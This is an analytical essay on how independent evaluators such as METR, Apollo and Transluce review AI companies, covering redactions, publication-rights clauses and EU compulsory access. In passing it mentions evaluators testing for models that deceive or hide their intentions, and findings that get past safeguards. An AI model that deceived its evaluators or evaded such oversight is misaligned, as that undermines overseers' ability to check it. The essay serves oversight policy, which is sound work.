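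Some of METR's evidence is public. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because the tests had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

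A sceptic could therefore accept all the published data and still believe the acceleration was modest. METR had further reasons to settle on two, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing the missing evidence, which included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The details of bottlenecks are an especially serious loss, because readers want to know whether research will keep speeding up, and that depends on what might hold it back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis. Without it, outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or which possible obstacles it had ruled out.

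The public could not read about the estimates of algorithmic progress, but it could read some much weaker evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, voting by emoji in informal Slack polls, estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run.

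Anthropic also stopped METR partway through checking how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. This may matter more than a missing paragraph to anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic uses its resources as its public statements suggest. To its credit, METR told readers about the cancelled check.

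Because so much evidence was missing, readers had to rely on METR's judgement, which made its possible biases more important. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What Anthropic said in August

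METR's access let it reveal something that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible.

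METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was technically defensible, but it was misleadingly precise because the difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing Anthropic's models. Because the wording was private, Anthropic could have used its redaction rights to hide the comparison. It let METR publish the comparison, which is evidence that the company did not cut everything that made it look bad.

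### Whether the October terms would have changed the result

METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment and from the review of Anthropic's August risk report published alongside it. Press coverage three weeks earlier, in October, had suggested that Anthropic had given up much of its control over METR's reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto the evaluators' conclusions or silence them. EconoTimes described a remaining power to require redactions of "certain sensitive findings".

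METR began the assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge and two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so the two sides had probably agreed its terms earlier and kept them when Anthropic offered narrower ones. If so, Anthropic did not break its October promise, but the first major report after the announcement had weaker protections than readers of the announcement would have expected.

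Narrower terms might not have preserved much of the missing evidence. In October, Anthropic gave computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that it could not share publicly. Estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what slows training down fit that description well. In a study of AI research, this category can cover nearly everything important, even if it looks narrow in an announcement about AI safety.

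Because Anthropic had no veto, METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. If Anthropic had vetoed the report, readers might have known none of this. But the right to publish a conclusion is less useful when the company can remove the reasons for believing it.

### The dispute with Parliament

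The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tried to obtain the missing evidence. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report by 4 December. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic would have to explain each cut separately if it did not comply.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote to the committee that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White gave this reason for the cuts in general and did not address each one. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

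Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have a case for not publishing the material, but argued that the company could still show it privately to a committee whose job was to scrutinise AI. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on the main point. MPs do not build AI models, so letting them read the report would help a rival only if someone leaked it or its contents. White explains in the letter why Anthropic does not want competitors to have the information, but not why a few MPs could not read it under supervision.

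However, a committee might disclose what it receives. In 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. It had obtained them from a company that was suing Facebook, so it had not broken a promise to Facebook, but Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably want firm guarantees before handing anything over. MPs would also need help judging technical estimates that METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about.

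Anthropic could meet both concerns by letting a few committee members read the full report at its London office, with a technical adviser the committee chose. They could then tell the public whether the redactions seemed justified and whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions. METR did similar work in 2025, when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report. METR wrote the redacted report in November 2026, so someone else would have to make that comparison.

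White's promise to keep assessing the trade-off would be more useful if it included a date. Details of how a company trained its models in the summer of 2026 will probably help competitors much less a year or two later. Anthropic could commit to reviewing each redaction after a fixed period and releasing whatever was no longer sensitive. The releases would come too late for decisions that governments have to make now, but they would help outsiders check whether METR had interpreted the evidence well and decide how far to trust its next report.

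### Unwelcome findings that METR published

METR has still published criticism that Anthropic had reasons to dislike. In May it said, unusually directly, that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate AI research. Six months later, METR reported such an acceleration inside the company.

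In November, METR added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra went further in a personal post that Mowshowitz quotes, concluding from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

These publications are strong evidence that Anthropic does not use its review rights to censor criticism. The company could remove non-public information from the November review, but METR still told readers that the threshold might have been crossed. In the cases METR has described, companies mostly removed evidence and left METR's conclusions unchanged.

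Each of these findings could have been more damaging, though. METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe from current models was low. The November finding also supported Anthropic's public position. Amodei had been calling since September for companies to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company loses little by letting an evaluator publish a conclusion it already shares. The record doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a finding that would cost it much more, such as a recommendation to stop using one of its most valuable models.

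METR has repeatedly said that redactions did not affect its conclusions. It can reach the same conclusions before and after a cut because it has seen the evidence either way. However, readers who have not seen the removed evidence may have no good reason to prefer METR's conclusions to someone else's.

### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before the November report, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In her view, outside scientists will usually have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should be able to read a report and form their own opinion on difficult scientific questions without relying on the evaluators' judgement.

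She gives three reasons. AI companies could learn in detail how others monitor and align their models, which is hard to do privately because competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing information. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could join the debate about safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by using one that was too friendly.

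Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the result about as well as she could. She accepts that evaluators will have to redact some details to protect companies' intellectual property. The November report was much further from her ideal, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

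Her third reason is the most persuasive in light of that report. Someone who suspects that METR exaggerated the acceleration, or was too cautious about it, can challenge its analysis of the benchmark scores but not the weight it gave to the hidden evidence. METR may have judged everything well, but it can't earn a reputation for good judgement from work that nobody else can check.

Her first reason is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, because she wants publication to help competitors learn from one another, and Anthropic redacted the November report to prevent that. She and Anthropic can still agree about much of the evidence. If Anthropic finds a better way to catch a model that hides its intentions, the public benefits when OpenAI copies it. But anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly should hope that OpenAI doesn't find out about a faster way to train models if Anthropic discovers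 one.

Anthropic's secrecy therefore has a real safety justification as well as a commercial one. Both reasons usually justify the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell which is driving the decision. According to Brinsa, McCandlish gave both reasons when he defended the redactions, saying that the details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up.

Some of the conflict would disappear if companies reported how fast they are progressing without revealing their methods. If they published a rough range for algorithmic progress, the public would learn something important and competitors would learn little they could copy. Evidence of rapid progress might still encourage rivals to invest more, even if they didn't know how it was achieved.

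Bottlenecks are more difficult, because both governments and rivals can use the information. If a shortage of computing power is all that stops Anthropic from moving much faster, governments need to know, since they might have little time left and could slow progress by controlling the supply of chips. Publishing that detail could be a mistake, because rivals would learn what to buy, but hiding it from everyone outside Anthropic and METR leaves governments to plan without it. Confidential access for government scientists, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, would suit this kind of evidence better than full publication or full secrecy.

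## Publication rights agreed before the work begins

Pre-agreed publication rights are contract terms, set before anyone knows the results, that specify what an evaluator may publish, when, and what the host may remove. METR's November assessment lost most of its best evidence under terms that METR and Anthropic had probably settled before work began in August. Anthropic has since offered METR terms that narrow what Anthropic can redact, but the offer came too late for that report.

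### Why timing matters

Suppose an AI company and an evaluator are discussing whether the company may hold back a report for three months. Before testing starts, the company can't be sure whether the delay would postpone an embarrassing finding or a favourable one it wants to show customers, so it has some reason to ask only for the time it needs to check the draft. Once the results are in, it knows what it would gain from a delay.

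Evaluators also have more bargaining power at the start, when they can refuse bad terms without losing any work. Once the report is finished, they may need the company's consent for months of work to benefit the public.

Even before the work begins, the company usually knows more than the evaluator about the likely results. Factories in Gujarat had a fair idea of how much they polluted, and Anthropic had estimated its own research speed-up before METR did. A company that expects bad results can ask for a veto from the outset. Negotiating early doesn't remove this advantage, but it means the evaluator can still walk away.

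Agreeing early can also lock in an unfair clause. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, signed a contract to compare Synthroid, a thyroid drug, with cheaper versions. The contract, signed before either side knew the result, barred her from publishing without the manufacturer's written consent. Her team found that the drugs were equivalent, but in January 1995, under threat of a lawsuit, it withdrew an article that the medical journal JAMA had already accepted. The article appeared in April 1997, after the company had published its own critical analysis of her data.

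### The Washington body-camera trial

A public research plan can protect a result even when the researchers work for the government they are studying. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock ran a trial of body-worn cameras with Washington's Metropolitan Police Department through the Lab @ DC, a research team inside the city government.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,189 of the trial's 2,224 officers to wear cameras and the other 1,035 to work without them. They then compared how often the two groups used force and drew complaints from the public, as well as their arrests and what happened to cases in court. Before analysing the results, they posted their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers register studies.

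Cameras made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The city published this in October 2017, and a journal article followed in 2019. The result was awkward for the city, which had already bought the cameras. It also disappointed people who had read about an earlier trial in Rialto, California, where officers used much less force on shifts with cameras. That trial had only 54 officers, and the police chief was one of the researchers.

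The public plan mattered because the Washington team measured many outcomes. If a programme has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. A team that wanted to please the mayor could have led its report with that result. Anyone could compare the Washington report with the plan and see whether the researchers had done this.

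Outsiders also knew from the plan that results were coming, so the city could not easily have suppressed them. But the plan gave the researchers no legal right to publish, and a null result about cameras is less damaging than evidence of misconduct. The trial is also weaker evidence about cameras than its size suggests, because officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them. Both groups may have behaved better as a result, which would hide some of the effect.

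AI evaluators can copy part of this. Apollo Research named the four areas it would examine at OpenAI before starting, and it has promised two reports, one about training and the other about testing, internal use and detection, so readers will notice if the second never appears. OpenAI's own definition of a safety claim would also help. According to Constantin, the company should state which risks such a claim addresses, when it applies and what assumptions it depends on. Before seeing any data, an evaluator could publish the exact claim and the result that would count against it.

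A plan can't list everything in advance, because evaluators also look for behaviour nobody expected. They could follow the plan for the main tests and label anything else as exploratory.

### Facebook's 2020 election studies

Academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election had stronger publication rights than most embedded researchers. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. The academics took no pay from Facebook (now Meta) and filed their analysis plans in advance. They had "control rights", which gave them the final say over the analysis and the text. The company could check drafts for legal and privacy problems but could not block a result.

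In one experiment, thousands of consenting users saw the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithm-ranked feed, for three months around the election. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The first four articles from the project appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom Meta did not pay. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it should not be a model for future work. Although Meta had kept its promises, the academics could study only what it had agreed to let them study.

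One weakness was that only Meta's staff could handle the raw data. This protected users' privacy, but the academics had to rely on the staff to tell them what data existed. They could have the final say over an analysis and still miss a useful dataset because they didn't know it existed.

The contract also left Meta free to change its platforms during the research. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an unusual version of the algorithm. Facebook had announced some of these changes at the time, but a reader could still easily take the articles as findings about its normal feed. An AI company could create the same problem by monitoring its models more closely while evaluators are on site.

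The academics' rights also did not oblige Meta to give any researchers access again. In August 2024, less than three months before the next presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outside researchers had used to track what spread on its platforms.

### What the 2026 agreements say

The table compares public descriptions of the agreements, and the contracts may contain more. Transluce published the fullest terms. The other descriptions come from OpenAI, Apollo's statement as quoted by Mowshowitz, and, for METR's work at Anthropic, the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). "Not found" marks a point missing from these descriptions.

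| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | None | Apollo will publish two reports | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Both publish independently |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
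| Time for review | Not found | OpenAI can request a delay; limit not found | OpenAI sees the report early and can request a delay; limit not found | OpenAI can request a delay; limit not found |
| Disclosure of limits | METR may describe the redactions and say whether they are justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Transluce may say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Not found |
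| Refused access requests | Not found | Apollo will list questions it could not assess | Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions and their effect | Not found |
| Employee statements | Anthropic encourages staff to talk; publication rule not found | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence | OpenAI has an attestation process; details for Transluce not found | OpenAI has an attestation process; details not found |
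| Appeal | Not found | OpenAI has a dispute process; details not found | To executives and a board committee | OpenAI has a dispute process; details not found |
| Full report to another body | Not found | Not found | To the same board committee | Not found |

METR has better terms on vetoes and redaction at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI, at least on paper. Transluce has published more about appeals and refused requests than METR has. None of the descriptions of these agreements covers every clause, and those of METR's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI have the most gaps. The gaps matter more for METR, because Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

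### Vetoes and grounds for redaction

A ban on vetoes ensures the public gets some report even if the host objects to the findings, but it can fail if the host keeps a veto over one important subject. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but its agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing any results about such models.

Suppose OpenAI's tests catch deception in 90% of cases in a released model and in 40% of cases in an internal one. Transluce could publish the 90% figure but not the 40%, so its report would be accurate but far too reassuring. Transluce disclosed this restriction before it started work, so careful readers will know that something may be missing, but not whether it was good or bad news.

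OpenAI may have good reasons to keep an unreleased model's abilities, or even its existence, secret. But a company could protect those secrets and still allow publication by letting evaluators describe the result without naming the model, or by lifting the ban when it releases the model. The public terms don't specify whether Transluce may publish its results on an internal model once OpenAI releases it.

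A closed list of grounds for secrecy is meant to stop the host from inventing new ones after it has seen the report. Сизов gives three examples from Anthropic's categories: customer data, material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, and information about its model architectures. People can usually agree on what counts as customer data. Information about architectures is harder to separate from an evaluator's findings, because evidence that a company has found a much more efficient way to build models may also hint at how it did so.

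The grounds for redacting Transluce's report are much broader because they include "non-public information". That covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, since the main reason to embed someone is to let them see what isn't public. Apollo's terms also say that OpenAI may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, but a company can nearly always give another reason for removing an embarrassing confidential document.

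It is also unclear how binding OpenAI's requests are. Apollo and Transluce both write that OpenAI may "request" redactions, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's report. An evaluator that can refuse a request has much more control than one that can only complain. Kasenda and colleagues could not distinguish a veto from a right of review in drug-trial protocols because the protocols were so ambiguous. AI evaluators could avoid that confusion by publishing the wording of their redaction clauses.

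### Time to review and time to fix

The host needs time to check facts, and sometimes to repair a fault before attackers learn about it. OpenAI's September principles included time for companies to fix the problems found before publication. This delay is sensible for a finding such as a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards.

Computer security has a well-tested way to limit such delays. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes the details if it is still unfixed by then. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. If publication instead has to wait for the repair, a company can hold back a report on a problem it does not know how to fix.

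A 90-day wait to publish would be long in AI. Transluce's six weeks began in early December and should end in mid-January. A 90-day wait from then would last until mid-April, probably after Transluce and OpenAI had begun the fuller assessment they plan for early 2027. Transluce might be negotiating broader access, or already using it, before the public could read the first report.

Most findings don't need such a delay. If an evaluator finds that a company's training rewarded deception, publishing that conclusion gives attackers little they can use. The evaluator could publish the conclusion immediately and delay only the exact prompts or code that would help an attacker.

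### Disclosure of limits and refused requests

If evaluators have the right to disclose the limits on their work, readers can discount a report that lacks important evidence. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot. The three best-documented agreements word the right differently, in ways that could matter.

METR may tell the public whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess those conclusions. Transluce says it can report whether OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted our conclusions". After a cut like those in METR's November report, an evaluator's conclusions may be unchanged even though readers have lost nearly all the evidence for them. Apollo is clearly allowed to disclose that loss. Transluce's wording may also allow this, but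 not explicitly.

In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Any evaluator could adopt this practice, which lets readers see which claims they can check for themselves.

The right to publish is most useful if evaluators can use it before they finish their work. Apollo complained about its access in early December, while it was still negotiating with OpenAI, so public pressure could still change the outcome. A complaint in the final report would have come too late to improve the work. OpenAI's irritated reply shows that evaluators face backlash for speaking up, even when their contract allows it.

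A list of refused requests shows readers what evidence was withheld before it could reach a draft. Transluce's promise to publish one is among the best terms in any of the agreements, but it has two weaknesses. Evaluators can't request a document they don't know exists, which was a problem for the Facebook academics. The host can also leave a request unanswered. Transluce has about 30 working days inside OpenAI, so a two-week wait would use up a third of them without producing a refusal to list. A contract could treat a request as refused if the host has not answered within a few days.

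None of these disclosures gives an evaluator the evidence it lacks. Faisal reports that Nightingale thought Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was there to examine. If that is right, Apollo's freedom to explain the problem will save readers from false reassurance, but they still won't know whether OpenAI's models are safe.

### What employees tell evaluators

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that assessors have a process for getting statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

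OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule. An employee may be wrong about another team's work, joking, or repeating a rumour, and readers could mistake a remark over lunch for the company's position. A formal statement is also in some ways more useful than an anonymous one, because outsiders can hold the company to it later.

But the rule works badly for the statements that matter most. If an employee says that managers ignored a warning, the managers have a reason not to confirm it. Asking for confirmation may also expose the employee. If only three people knew about the warning, OpenAI can guess who mentioned it. Apollo might then protect its source by not asking, but it would have no refusal to report.

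Looking for independent evidence first would be safer, though asking for one particular log or document may itself hint at who the source is unless Apollo requests a larger set of records at the same time. A better rule would let the evaluator publish an unattributed account when a document or a second employee supports it, with the company's reply beside it so that readers can decide whom to believe.

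Anthropic is more relaxed about the conversations themselves, and encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. Staff will probably speak more frankly as a result, although they would be wise to ask what METR may publish from these conversations.

### Appeals and the full report

An appeal is meant to prevent an official who dislikes a finding from making the final decision on whether to cut it. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it must first raise the issue with its contact there. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and if that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

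This is a real safeguard, especially for results on internal-only models, because someone above the managers responsible for a model will learn what Transluce found, and those managers won't be able to soften it first.

Transluce calls the committee independent. It is independent of OpenAI's managers but less so of OpenAI's success, because the Foundation controls the company and held about a quarter of its shares after a restructuring in October 2025. The committee's members may take safety very seriously, but outsiders can't check what they do with an unpublished report. The public terms don't say whether the members must reply to Transluce or how quickly, and in a six-week pilot, a month-long appeal would have nearly the same effect as a refusal.

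Sending the full report to a body outside the company would protect the public better. Anthropic's dispute with Parliament is partly about whether anyone outside Anthropic and METR should see the missing evidence, and a contract could have settled that in August. The recipient would need technical staff and secure storage for the report. It should also be free to say publicly whether the redacted material changes the conclusions.

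### AEF-1 and evaluators' own policies

Evaluators have begun to write down what they expect from any host. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare a report on OpenAI with one on Anthropic without searching each for footnotes about access. However, documenting bad conditions doesn't improve them, and Transluce could complete the form accurately even if OpenAI refused every request.

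The Forum's September letter asked for more, including editorial control and the same access as senior staff. METR's published terms at Anthropic come closest to meeting those requests. Transluce has editorial control, with two large exceptions, but much less access.

Unlike a contract, an evaluator's own policies bind only the evaluator. Transluce has an independence and transparency policy, and METR publishes its principles for working with AI companies. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it tries to reduce conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain. A company can't change these policies when it dislikes a result. But if METR promises readers that it will disclose every cut, it needs the company's agreement to keep that promise without breaching a confidentiality clause.

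An evaluator can also strengthen its negotiating position with a policy that names terms it will never accept. In June 2026, METR worked under terms that required OpenAI's approval, and by October it had an agreement with Anthropic that included no veto. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all publicly refused vetoes, a company that wanted one would have to find a less respected evaluator and explain the choice.

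Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed research administrators at American medical schools and reported in 2005 that more than 85% would reject a contract that let an industry sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. A drug company that insisted on a veto would have had trouble finding a leading school to run its trial. AI evaluators have less bargaining power, because they depend on a few companies for access and those companies can do without them. They would still have more influence by refusing together to accept a veto than by each refusing privately.

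### A model set of clauses

The following clauses draw on the police, medical, social media and AI cases. None of the agreements in the table is known to contain them all. The time limits are suggestions.

1. The evaluator decides what to publish, and the host has no veto. The evaluator may report results on unreleased models without identifying them, and may publish the details once the host releases the model.
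2. The host may remove only personal or customer data, legally privileged material, details that would help an attacker, and trade secrets of kinds listed in the contract. It must give the ground for each cut and offer a less precise version where one would protect the secret.
3. The host has 14 days to review a draft, after which the evaluator may publish. It may delay details of an unfixed security flaw for up to 90 days, but not the conclusion.
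4. The evaluator may describe the limits on its work at any time, including the number of cuts, their effect on its conclusions and on readers, and whether it thinks them justified.
5. The host answers requests for access within three working days, and silence counts as a refusal. The evaluator publishes a list of requests and answers. The host also reports any change it makes during the assessment to the models, tests or monitoring under review.
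6. Employees may speak to the evaluator without approval or punishment. The evaluator may publish what they say, without names, if a document or a second person supports it, and the host may add a reply.
7. A person whom both sides chose before the work began, and whom neither employs, settles disputes within ten working days.
8. A named body outside the company receives the full report when the host does, and may comment publicly on the redactions.
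9. These rights continue if the host ends the work early. If the host later gives any evaluator better publication terms, they also apply to reports not yet published.

Companies will probably resist the sixth and eighth clauses most, because those would let confidential information reach people they don't control. An evaluator that can't get every clause should insist on the first, the fourth and the right to publish if the work ends early. Those three would at least let it tell the public what it concluded, what it was not allowed to show and whether the company asked it to leave.

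## Access and appointment that the host cannot refuse

A contract can protect an evaluator only if the host agrees to sign it. Police forces cannot always refuse outside scrutiny, because a judge or legislature can decide who gets access and what they may see. American courts appoint monitors to oversee police reform, and England and Wales have a permanent police inspectorate. AI rules have begun to limit companies' ability to refuse evaluators, though only slightly.

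### Court monitors and the police inspectorate

In 1994 Congress let the federal government sue police forces over patterns of unconstitutional conduct. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a federal judge approves and can enforce. A monitor, usually a team of lawyers, former police chiefs and academics, then checks whether the force makes the reforms it agreed to.

The inspectorate dates from 1856. It inspects all 43 local forces in England and Wales, whether or not anyone has accused them of anything.

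| | US court monitor | Inspectorate for England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A judge, usually after the city and the Justice Department agree on a candidate | The Crown, on ministers' advice |
| Who pays | The city | Mainly the Home Office |
| What it can demand | What the decree lists, typically documents, data, entry to premises and interviews | Documents, information and entry to police premises |
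| If the force refuses | The judge can hold the city in contempt | The High Court can treat the refusal as contempt |
| Reports to | The judge | The home secretary and local police commissioners, with an annual report to Parliament |
| What the public sees | Regular reports, after both sides have commented on drafts | Every report, minus anything inspectors think would harm national security or endanger someone |

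The inspectorate's rule on publication is better than any in the 2026 AI agreements. Inspectors decide what to leave out, and can do so on only two grounds. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company under review asks for the cuts or makes them.

In 2014 the inspectorate used its access to compare the crimes that the public had reported to the police with those that officers had recorded. It estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. Forces with bad records could not opt out, so the estimate avoided the distortion that arises when only successful forces admit researchers. An AI inspector with similar powers could compare a random sample of a model's sessions with the incidents that the company had logged.

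### Problems with monitors and inspectors

Monitors are expensive and often stay for a long time. Baltimore's decree caps the monitor's fees at $1.475 million a year, and Chicago's at $2.85 million. Oakland's police settled a private lawsuit in 2003 by agreeing to reforms that were supposed to take about five years, but the department was still under court oversight more than 20 years later. Slow reform may explain most of that, but a monitor who certifies that a force has finished its reforms ends their own contract. An embedded evaluator who wants to be invited back has the opposite incentive, to be too lenient. In 2021 the US attorney general, Merrick Garland, called for caps on monitors' fees and for a hearing after five years on whether to end each new decree.

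A court appointment doesn't rule out personal ties either. Detroit's monitor resigned in 2009 after the judge learned of undisclosed contacts with the former mayor, including personal meetings.

The greatest weakness is political. The Justice Department began investigating the Minneapolis police in April 2021, after an officer murdered George Floyd, and reached a settlement with the city in January 2025. The Trump administration abandoned the settlement that May, before a judge approved it, and the court dismissed the case. After four years there was still no federal monitor, although a separate agreement with the state of Minnesota survived.

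Baltimore's settlement faced the same danger in 2017. The new administration asked for more time to review it, but the judge refused and signed it. The resulting decree outlasted that administration. A settlement is therefore much safer once a court has approved it.

The inspectorate doesn't need a lawsuit, but it depends more on ministers. The home secretary approves its inspection programme, can order extra inspections and has a large say in who leads it. In 2012 Theresa May chose Tom Winsor, who had just written a review of police pay for the government, as the first chief inspector from outside the police. As an outsider he was less likely to go easy on the police out of loyalty, but he owed his job to a minister whose policies he might have to criticise. In 2021 one of the inspectorate's own editors complained that it had backed the government's plans to restrict protests before it finished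 gathering evidence.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory access in AI. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is complying, if the company's documents don't show this, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

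The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the systems that run it, up to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission may also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On paper, the Commission can compel a company to provide much of the access that Altman promised in September and that OpenAI's pilots lack.

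The main gap is that the list of possible access covers models, code and infrastructure but not conversations with staff. It is also doubtful whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, because the duties it imposes are mostly for models on the European market.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The company may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. It must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with any AI company, and whether they have had contracts with each other over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. This is sensible, since an expert can want repeat work from a regulator too.

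Under these tests, the independence of nearly every leading evaluator would be in question. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all had agreements with OpenAI in late 2026, and Transluce uses OpenAI's computing resources. The Commission only has to take such ties into account, so it could still appoint these evaluators.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) called the criteria in the March draft weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The medicines agency checks for industry jobs held in the past three years, and the food safety agency asks for interests from the past five. Uuk also wanted experts to declare their interests, and the final regulation requires this.

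But Uuk recognised that strict rules could leave too few qualified people and proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would rule them out. Throughout, experts would have to wait a year after an evaluation before working for a provider. That seems a good compromise, because experts are probably more tempted to favour a future employer than a past one.

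Uuk's most important objection was that the draft did not require the Commission to publish what it found. The final rules bar the experts from disclosing confidential information. The Commission might therefore see everything inside a company and tell the public less than METR did in November. Bank supervision has the same weakness. Uuk suggested publishing a summary of each evaluation with trade secrets removed. This would fix most of the problem if the Commission, rather than the company, decided what counted as a trade secret.

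### Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The Commission will evaluate few models itself. For routine testing, the EU relies on its voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company following the code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong reason to sign. Meta nevertheless declined to sign in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with outside testing. Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions:

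- The model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The company makes this judgement itself.
- The company searched early for a suitable evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could weaken their bargaining power. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all refused to work under a veto, a company that insisted on one might find no evaluator and release the model anyway. Regulators could prevent this by not counting a search as genuine if the company offered unacceptable terms.

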